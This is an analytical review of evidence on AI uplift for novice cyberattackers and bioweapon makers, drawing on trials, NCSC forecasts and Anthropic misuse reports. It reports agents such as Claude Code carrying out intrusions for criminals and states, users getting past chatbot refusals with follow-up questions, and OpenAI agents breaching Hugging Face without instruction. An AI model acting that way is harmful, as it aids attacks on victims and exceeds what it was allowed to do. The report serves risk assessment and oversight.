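*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that AISI commissioned, with 157 participants ranging from novices to people with technical backgrounds. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks. The researchers randomly gave half of them access to AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half no AI.

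Most of the chatbots' estimated effects were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the two harder attacks with or without them. On the easiest attack, the chatbots raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices' gains were largest on the first questions, which suggests that the chatbots helped them get started more than finish. The trial had fewer than 80 people in each half, divided again by skill, so it could reliably detect only large effects.

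The chatbots' safeguards may also have reduced the effect. Half the people with AI access had a chatbot refuse at least one question, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups.

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Less than a month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of giving the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the total cost was less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no meaningful cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze.

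In the later study, researchers rather than novices operated the program, and some beginners might have trouble installing it. One model used progress that another had left in the test system, which saved it time and money. The test systems also had no defenders, so Sperisen and colleagues call for future tests with people who can detect and counter an attack. Still, the gap between almost nobody finishing in eight hours and a program finishing in one is much too large for these details to explain.

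An assessor who read only the May report could reasonably have concluded that the chatbots of August 2025 gave beginners little help with hacking. By the time RAND published the report, the public could already buy something much more capable for a few dollars, so the finding's as-of date has to be the date of the models, not the report's publication date.

### Models that anyone can download

The RAND results concern models that a company runs on its own computers, where it can refuse requests and close accounts. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable equipment can run a copy without supervision.

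AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. If the same lag applied to the skills RAND tested, an open model would have matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, between June and September. An assessment that relies on a company's safeguards to keep beginners from using such skills may therefore be valid for only a few months.

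The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to limit a model's hacking skills before publishing it. TechInformed had reported that Moonshot's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, completed a simulated network attack. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the removal and 33% for its predecessor.

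The removal therefore took 9.5 points, or about a sixth, off what would have been a gain of 57.5. Most of the improvement presumably came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it further, perhaps on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

AISI calls the risk of misuse from open models "persistent and irreversible". If OpenAI finds it has underestimated what beginners can do with Astra, it can restrict access the same day. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November and can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so it had to review its assumptions about attackers before then for the review to affect who could use the model.

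## The UK's dated cyber forecasts and what attackers then did

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has tried to predict what real attackers will do with AI, whereas hacking tests measure what a model can do in a simulated network. Unlike most assumptions about attacker skill, the NCSC's forecasts have an end date. They also distinguish between skilled and unskilled attackers, so a reader can check what the NCSC expected of beginners.

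### The forecast of January 2024

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out on 24 January 2024 and drew on classified intelligence as well as public sources. It covers "the next two years", though some of its predictions run "to 2025" and one runs for only eighteen months. A prediction "to 2025" could have expired at the start or end of that year.

The wording of the probabilities is more exact, because British intelligence analysts use a shared yardstick that ties each phrase to a range of likelihoods. The phrases in the NCSC's assessments include, from least to most likely, "remote chance", "unlikely", "realistic possibility", "likely", "highly likely" and "almost certain".

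The 2024 assessment also has a table of the gains the NCSC expected for three groups of attackers. "Lateral movement" means moving through a network after breaking in, and "exfiltration" means copying data out.

| Activity | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies that sell to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
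| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and obtaining their passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, though from a low base |
| Making tools such as malware | Uplift a "realistic possibility" | Minimal | Moderate, though from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | No uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

On the NCSC's scale, "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift", and "significant uplift" ranks highest. The NCSC doesn't say how large a gain each term means, so nobody can measure whether a gain was moderate or significant.

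The NCSC expected AI to make it easier for novices to gain access to systems and gather information. It was less consistent about malware. In the table, it rated the gain in tools as moderate for novices and minimal for organised criminals. But in the text, it predicted that malware development would continue to rely on human expertise, and that any limited gain would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable. A beginner who wrote working malware with AI would therefore be consistent with the table but not with the text.

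The NCSC made one explicit assumption, that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the period, and advised keeping it under review. It didn't specify who should review it or what would count as a breakthrough. It also said that more numerous, more complex and more damaging attacks would indicate that attackers had learned to use AI effectively.

### The forecasts to 2027 and 2028

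The NCSC published its next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, described it as a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor. The assessment kept the probability words and a stated period but dropped the table. It didn't review the 2024 predictions, and it replaced the assumption about breakthroughs with a warning that "technical surprise is likely".

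The NCSC expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and sell the resulting tools as a service. It said this would help novices improve "from a low base", the same phrase it had used 16 months earlier. If novices had made the gains predicted in 2024, their base was no longer as low, so readers needed to know whether the NCSC meant novices' skill in 2024 or their skill at the time of the new forecast.

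It predicted that, in the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in the most advanced attacks. It also said that fully automating such attacks from start to finish was "unlikely" before 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved.

A third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, appeared in autumn 2026 and looks ahead to 2028. The agency had begun using that date in public by June. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a defence think tank's account of remarks by the NCSC's chief executive, reports a forecast that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. In 2025 the NCSC had called it "almost certain" that AI would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027. The later forecast uses a weaker probability term and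 a later date, but it also predicts exploitation at scale, which is a larger change, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the NCSC had become more or less worried.

### Criminals in 2025

Anthropic, which investigates misuse of its Claude models, published the first detailed cases that can be compared with these forecasts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published that August, describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The criminal targeted at least 17, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, with some higher, and suggests that the campaign may have reached all 17 organisations within a month.

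Anthropic called the criminal in this case "sophisticated", although the case is sometimes taken as proof that anybody can now be a hacker. The attacker gave Claude a set of preferred methods to follow, but Claude also made tactical and strategic decisions. The case shows one capable person doing the work of a team, so the attacker gained labour more than skill.

Another case is better evidence about beginners. A person with only basic coding skills used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. According to Anthropic, the seller apparently couldn't write or fix the essential parts without Claude. The seller first advertised it in January 2025, a year after the NCSC predicted that only capable attackers would gain from AI in this area.

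The NCSC had also considered it "almost certain" that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. It correctly predicted that such tools would be sold, but this seller wasn't capable without AI. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the number of buyers who used the ransomware successfully, so the case is better evidence of who can make such a product than of the damage it did.

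Anthropic also found North Korean workers using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies, which earned money for the regime in breach of sanctions. These workers used to need years of training, and North Korea's capacity to train them limited the scheme. With Claude, people who couldn't otherwise write basic code passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. North Korea was therefore employing novices, whom the NCSC's table had put in a separate column from states.

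### What 832 banned accounts can show

Individual cases can't show how common something is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activities to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations.

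They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. It measures how concerning a case of AI misuse is, but doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts scored medium risk or higher, first six months | 33.5% |
| Accounts scored medium risk or higher, second six months | 56.1% |
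| Average number of techniques, least-skilled attackers | About 16 |
| Average number of techniques, most-skilled attackers | About 20 |
| Correlation between technical skill and the rest of the risk score | 0.28 |
| Accounts that used AI for lateral movement | 54 of 832 (6.5%) |

The two averages by skill come from Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study. The researchers removed skill from the risk score before calculating the correlation, because otherwise they would have been comparing skill partly with itself. A correlation of 0.28 means differences in skill account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score, so an attacker's skill is a weak guide to how Anthropic would rate the risk.

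Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk attackers from high-risk ones. The correlation is weak (0.28), which supports most of that conclusion, but it isn't zero. The study also can't show that skill used to matter more, because it has no equivalent figure from before AI. The score partly measures the model's contribution, so an expert who needed little help could score low and still be very dangerous.

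In the 2024 table, the NCSC expected AI to give novices no gain in lateral movement. Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skilled attackers using AI inside networks in the second half of the year, which suggests that this forecast was going out of date, but they don't report how many of the 54 accounts belonged to novices. More than 93% of the accounts didn't use AI for lateral movement, whereas 67% used it to develop malware. The NCSC was therefore right to rank lateral movement as the activity where AI would help least, but it ranked malware development too low.

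Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the rise from 33.5% to 56.1% may partly reflect better detection. If Anthropic became better at noticing serious misuse, the share of high scores would rise even if attackers behaved as before.

The study also includes only attackers who used Claude, were banned, and left enough evidence for Anthropic to map. It leaves out people who used other companies' models, ran open-weight models on their own computers or did without AI. Careless attackers may be easier to catch, so the study could contain too many beginners, but the need for detailed evidence could favour busy, ambitious attackers. Nobody can work out the overall effect from the accounts alone.

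### From helper to operator

In November 2025, six months after the NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027, Anthropic disclosed a suspected state-sponsored spying campaign in which Claude Code carried out most of the operation. Guru and colleagues gave the attacker the maximum risk score of 100. The group had used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts used, but it had built software that let the model carry out one stage after another, with people stepping in at only a few key moments.

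Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. One section is headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Some of the cases were large. A Russian spying operation targeted more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. A criminal broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, using AI agents for nearly all the work. In another breach, bulk theft began within hours of first access.

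Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. They show what some attackers could do, but can't be used to estimate how many were doing it. Not all of the attackers were beginners. Anthropic attributed the first operation to a group linked with Russian state espionage, and suspected that the criminals were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective already known for large data thefts. The heading fits some other cases better, such as that of a politically motivated hacker who sustained a campaign against several victims, which Anthropic judged would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

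None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models. Attackers achieved these results with its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

### Do beginners or mid-level groups gain most?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, disputes the emphasis on beginners, arguing that mid-level groups gain most from AI and that novices can't spot a model's errors. Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex and similarly judged that moderately skilled operators would benefit most. The 17-organisation extortion and the ShinyHunters cases fit this view well, because the people involved already knew how to run a criminal operation.

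The disagreement depends partly on what "most" means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI takes a beginner from one victim a year to five, and a gang from 20 victims to 60. The beginner has improved more in relative terms, fivefold against threefold, but the gang has added 40 victims to the beginner's four, so it would take ten such beginners to add as much harm. The gang matters more to someone estimating next year's damage, while beginners matter more to someone relying on the assumption that few people can carry out an attack, because there could be many of them.

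CSIS's point about errors was stronger when models mostly gave advice. A beginner who pastes in faulty code may not know why it failed, but an agent that runs the code can see the failure and try again. Claude Code finished RAND's challenges this way, with no meaningful cyber knowledge from the researchers. The ransomware seller also made a product, although they couldn't fix its essential parts.

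Other mistakes don't produce an error message. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran a large credential-theft operation but left passwords and a server address exposed. An agent can complete every task it receives and still leave its user easy to identify. Beginners may therefore be able to break in well before they can avoid arrest, so a threat model that assumes fear of arrest will deter attackers should treat those as separate skills.

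The evidence supports CSIS on where the largest documented attacks came from, but it doesn't justify leaving beginners out of a threat model, because at least a few have done things the NCSC expected only capable attackers to do.

### Autumn 2026

On 3 November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

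According to the NCSC's annual review, published the same day, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Most successful attacks still used familiar methods, and 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four common ways, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. These totals don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

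Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software built for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses was new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

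The NCSC wrote that the agents gave attackers no capability beyond what a typical attacker could already get, but also that they provided "an uplift in capability". Both can be true, because a typical attacker already knew the methods but lacked the time to try them all on every target, and the agents work quickly, thoroughly and cheaply. For a beginner, they could also supply the skill. The agents are noisy, so defenders can detect them easily for now.

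Figures from Japan point in the same direction. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the number of reports doesn't show how many do, or how skilled the attackers were.

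More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck figures in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). At that rate, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. These figures don't show how many people exploited each flaw.

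### Which predictions held

| NCSC prediction | What happened by early December 2026 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: gains in malware "highly likely" only for capable attackers | A seller with basic coding skills advertised ransomware in January 2025 | Aged early |
| 2024: no gain for novices in lateral movement | Low- and mid-skilled attackers increasingly used AI inside networks by early 2026 | Probably aged around the end of its period |
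| 2024: capable groups "almost certain" to sell AI-enabled tools | Criminals sold them, but beginners could also make them or download free ones | Held, but incomplete |
| 2025: more attacks through existing methods, not new ones | The NCSC found a "marked rise" and nothing novel | Held |
| 2025: only highly capable states able to use AI's full potential in advanced attacks, in the near term | Attackers of every class had adopted the methods of the November 2025 campaign | Aged early |
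| 2025: fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027 | People still chose targets and reviewed stolen data in Anthropic's criminal cases | Held narrowly for criminals |

The NCSC predicted what attackers would do more accurately than who would be able to do it. In 2024 it did see a "realistic possibility" that expertise, equipment, time and money would matter less as better models spread, but it expected the change to take longer than it did.

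The last prediction in the table is still correct only because of how the NCSC worded it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without anyone telling them to, which comes closer to a fully automated attack than any of the criminal cases. Although people remained involved in the attacks Anthropic described, they didn't always have the skill the NCSC thought they would need.

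Some of these failures were visible because the 2024 table had a separate entry for each activity and type of attacker. A reader could see that "no uplift" in lateral movement was going out of date while the rest of the row still looked reasonable. A vaguer statement that AI would help attackers would have remained true but been useless. The probability words helped less, since a "highly likely" prediction should sometimes fail. One failure doesn't show that the NCSC was overconfident. Finding out would require scoring many predictions.

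The NCSC dropped the table in 2025, which made the next comparison harder. If it had repeated the table with its new expectations beside the old ones, readers could have seen whether it had changed its view of novices or only its wording.

Giving a forecast an end date also doesn't make anybody review it before then. The ransomware seller was advertising four months before the May 2025 assessment, but Anthropic didn't publish the case until three months after it. The NCSC may have known about such sellers from its own intelligence, but readers of its published forecast couldn't tell. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the UK, warned that AI would transform cyber capabilities in months, not years. The NCSC's first two assessments were 16 months apart, and neither gave a date for the next.

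On 1 December 2026 the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking range that AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says the progress of frontier models changes "the risk calculus for all organisations". Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 assessment had named a test result as a reason to reassess risk, so organisations that relied on them could not have planned for the December review.

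## Biological weapons and the need for laboratory skill

An AI agent can carry out much of a cyber attack for a beginner because the work happens on computers, but making a biological weapon also requires working with living material by hand. Many risk assessments therefore assume that even accurate written instructions are not enough, because laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into writing. On that assumption, even a chatbot that gives excellent instructions would enable few additional people to make such a weapon.

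The assumption that biological weapons require laboratory skill rests mainly on the history of weapons programmes, most of it from before 2000. Since 2025, researchers have also tested it with exam questions and with beginners in a real laboratory. AI models did far better than virologists on the questions, but beginners with AI models completed a core set of laboratory tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet.

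### Lessons from past programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, argues for the importance of tacit knowledge in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main example is two weapons that a Russian institute designed for the Soviet Union. The facilities that had to produce them received samples and extensive written procedures, but their staff couldn't make either weapon until its designers came to help. At a facility in Kazakhstan, production took five years, including three spent adapting the procedure to local conditions, and the result still differed from the original.

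The people who struggled worked for a state programme and had far more support than a terrorist would have. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that some skills belong to individuals, who may not know which of their habits matter. Other skills belong to a team and disappear when it breaks up, because no single member has all of them. Secret programmes usually start with little expertise, and avoiding detection makes it harder for their members to learn.

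She also objects that most assessments cover only the first stage, obtaining or designing a pathogen. Making a weapon takes several more stages, each with its own skills. As an invented example, suppose a group has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of five stages, which gives it about a 3% chance overall. An AI model that made the first stage certain to succeed would raise the overall chance to about 6%. An assessor who looked only at that stage would greatly overestimate the danger.

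Since the 1980s, people have predicted that one new technology after another would remove the need for skill, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the warnings about AI largely a repeat of those predictions. The failure of the earlier predictions is evidence for this view, much as decades of failed attacks are evidence that a cipher is strong. But those predictions were about earlier tools, none of which could answer a beginner's questions.

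The best-known case outside a government is the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members, some of them in prison, for a report first published in 2011 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Aum had plenty of money, members with science degrees and several years to work. It tried repeatedly to use biological weapons and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them. Its chemical weapons did work, and in March 1995 members released one on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people.

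Aum's failure shows that a degree doesn't prove skill and that money can't always buy it. It is weaker evidence of what the next group could do, because one group can fail for reasons that another avoids. Danzig and colleagues didn't find the case reassuring, and compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty.

Lack of skill may not be the only reason programmes fail. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the mere prospect of an inspection or police activity can lead a programme to stop work, move its equipment or destroy some of its stock, and cites Aum as one example. If policing explains some of these failures, an assessor who attributes them all to a lack of tacit knowledge will overestimate how much the need for such knowledge protects against attacks when policing is weak.

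### The challenge from Brent and McKelvey

RAND published the most direct challenge to the assumption on 31 December 2025. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge and inadequate tests "may create a false sense of security". The version posted that June, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, said more bluntly that assessments "mistakenly assume" that developing these weapons requires tacit knowledge.

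Brent and McKelvey examine the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, along with past efforts to document how to produce viruses. From these cases they identify elements of success in technical projects that a language model can put into words. They also report conversations with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about producing a live virus. They judge the models' guidance accurate and conclude that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

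The bomb is the weaker evidence because it was a chemical project. Aum made chemical weapons but failed with biological ones, so one person's success with chemistry doesn't show that biology is as easy for beginners. The conversations are more relevant, but they show only what a model can explain. Unlike a specialist, who can recognise an accurate answer, a beginner has to trust it and then carry it out.

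Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers this type of argument, though she doesn't name Brent and McKelvey. She thinks analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that somebody could write down. She argues that a person without basic knowledge can't tell whether a model's advice is right, and that even faultless instructions don't give anyone the skill to follow them or adapt them to a different laboratory.

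Her claim that beginners can't spot a model's mistakes matters less as models make fewer of them. Her other claim, that reading isn't the same as practising, doesn't depend on the model, although a model could still help somebody to practise.

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, take a position between the two. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use one term for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn:

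| Skill | Time needed to learn it |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a documented procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

These estimates are informed judgements, not measurements, based on the scientists' roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement, at the bottom of the table, is a real barrier, but they contend that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's Soviet example belongs in the fourth row because trained staff spent three years adapting a procedure. The two sides disagree mainly about how far down the table an attacker's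 skills must extend, which may depend on the weapon.

Jia and colleagues also give a number for the people who have the basic skills, which few threat models do. They cite an estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. At that rate, the United States would produce more than a million such graduates in a decade. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to perhaps "hundreds" of world-leading specialists. An assessor who writes that few people have the necessary skill could mean either group.

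### Exam questions for virologists

The most widely cited measurement is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory work. The questions often include images, and their writers tried to choose answers that nobody could find online. Epoch AI notes that expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their specialities, according to METR (2026).

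SecureBio released a revised version in July 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, gives results for 13 open models on the 107 questions that need no images. Experts scored 21.1% on those questions.

| Who took the test | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | Original | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 48% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Original | 57.4% |
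| Grok 4.6 | With images, release not stated | 67.4% |
| Virologists | July 2026, text only | 21.1% |
| Beam | July 2026, text only | 52% |
| GLM-5.2, the best of the 13 open models | July 2026, text only | 56.4% |

The Opus 4.5 score comes from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, and the Mythos Preview score from *RSP Evaluations*, a third party's notes on Anthropic's safety document for that model. The Grok score comes from the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published by the model's developer, SpaceXAI. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but models beat the experts by a wide margin on both.

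The test's scoring makes experts look less competent than they are. In the version that Reflection AI used, each question lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker scores only by selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time. The expert would get the whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.78⁶). A model that judged each statement correctly 94% of the time would score about 69%, about three times the expert's score.

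The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are supposed to draw on tacit knowledge, and they can have written answers because some tacit knowledge can be put into words. Jia and colleagues separate expert judgement that people could articulate but usually don't, physical skills such as muscle memory, and knowledge spread across a group. The test can measure only the first. A high score therefore shows that a model can supply some of what assessors used to call tacit knowledge, but not that its user can do the laboratory work.

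Companies also interpret the scores differently from ordinary readers. SpaceXAI uses the virology test, among others, to apply its safety thresholds, but outscoring experts is clearly not enough to cross them. Grok 4.6 scored about three times as high as the experts in the original test, yet the company placed it below the thresholds for knowledge that could help either research or weapons, and judged that it would give only limited help to someone already trained.

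### 153 beginners in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

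Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. There were five tasks, three of which together represented the main path to producing a virus. The researchers gave participants goals but no procedures, so they had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

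| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row is one person and could easily be due to chance. The difference in the second row narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The difference in the third row met that standard, but it was one of several comparisons and left out people who attended less often, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

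Very few participants finished, so the trial is less informative than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

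After the trial, the researchers combined results from all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A company with a threshold of "at least double" could not use this trial to show that its model fell below it, because the range includes 2. The range also includes 1, so the trial didn't establish that the models helped at all.

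The results for partial progress were more consistent. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and those who completed the cell-growing task did so about six days sooner. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the main result gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect, while the other results suggest modest help. That is a fair reading for the models of mid-2025.

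### Why the two results differ

A model can answer exam questions better than a virologist and still give a beginner little help, partly because experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant facts. A beginner in the laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, decide what matters and describe it. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the people with access to AI never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more were no more likely to complete the cell-growing task.

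Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some of the skill may therefore be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that written instructions have limits, but it weakens the idea that only a mentor can pass the skill on. The cell-growing task also weakens that idea, because more than half of the internet group completed it, although experts had expected it to be hard for people without a mentor.

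Beginners gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested beginners on biosecurity-related problems that needed no laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On some tasks they also did better than experts. The study appeared in the same month as the laboratory trial, so someone who read only one of them could have seen either a dramatic result or a null one.

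A reanalysis of the laboratory trial suggests that the missing factor of three is not tacit knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, worked with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to study participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one of the three core tasks, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing the hands-on work.

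Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people with AI had used both the right materials and a method that could work on their last attempt. Twelve of them completed the task, a success rate of 41%. The original analysis had recorded 56 people with AI as requesting the correct materials, which gives a success rate of about 21% and suggests that most people failed because they lacked practical skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those.

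The models had often given wrong advice about choices that required no manual skill, so an assessor can't count every laboratory failure as evidence for tacit knowledge. But the reanalysis doesn't prove that a better model would double the success rate. Hands-on work was still hard, since 17 of the 29 people failed, and they may have been more capable than the rest. Nobody can tell how the others would have done with better advice.

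According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This affects Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument where it relies on beginners being unable to spot errors. It doesn't affect her points about teams, scaling up production or the later stages of a weapons programme, none of which the trial included.

### Dating the trial

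The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. As with RAND's chatbot trial, the relevant date is that of the models, which changed during the trial. Participants began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available for roughly the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days.

The internet group had no AI, so the trial measured the total help from AI. In a 2026 trial, Reflection AI instead tested how much more a new model helps than an older one. It recruited 20 people without scientific backgrounds and gave each five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Half used Beam, its new model, and half used Kimi K3, an existing open model. Nobody did any laboratory work, so the trial measured planning, as Anthropic's weapons-planning trial did.

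Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection AI acknowledges that the trial was small and its results not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model offers "material" help to beginners. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group without AI. At most, it suggests that Beam didn't help beginners more than a model they could already download. The top scorer in the Kimi group had no scientific training but did far better than the other 19 participants, and a threat model has to account for such people as well as the average beginner.

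The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that future trials with newer models might find larger effects. Until someone publishes such a trial, the best evidence about beginners' hands-on work is for models more than a year old, while the exam scores are for models from the same year.

### What forecasters expected

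Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions for the share of beginners who would complete all three core tasks.

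| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everybody surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

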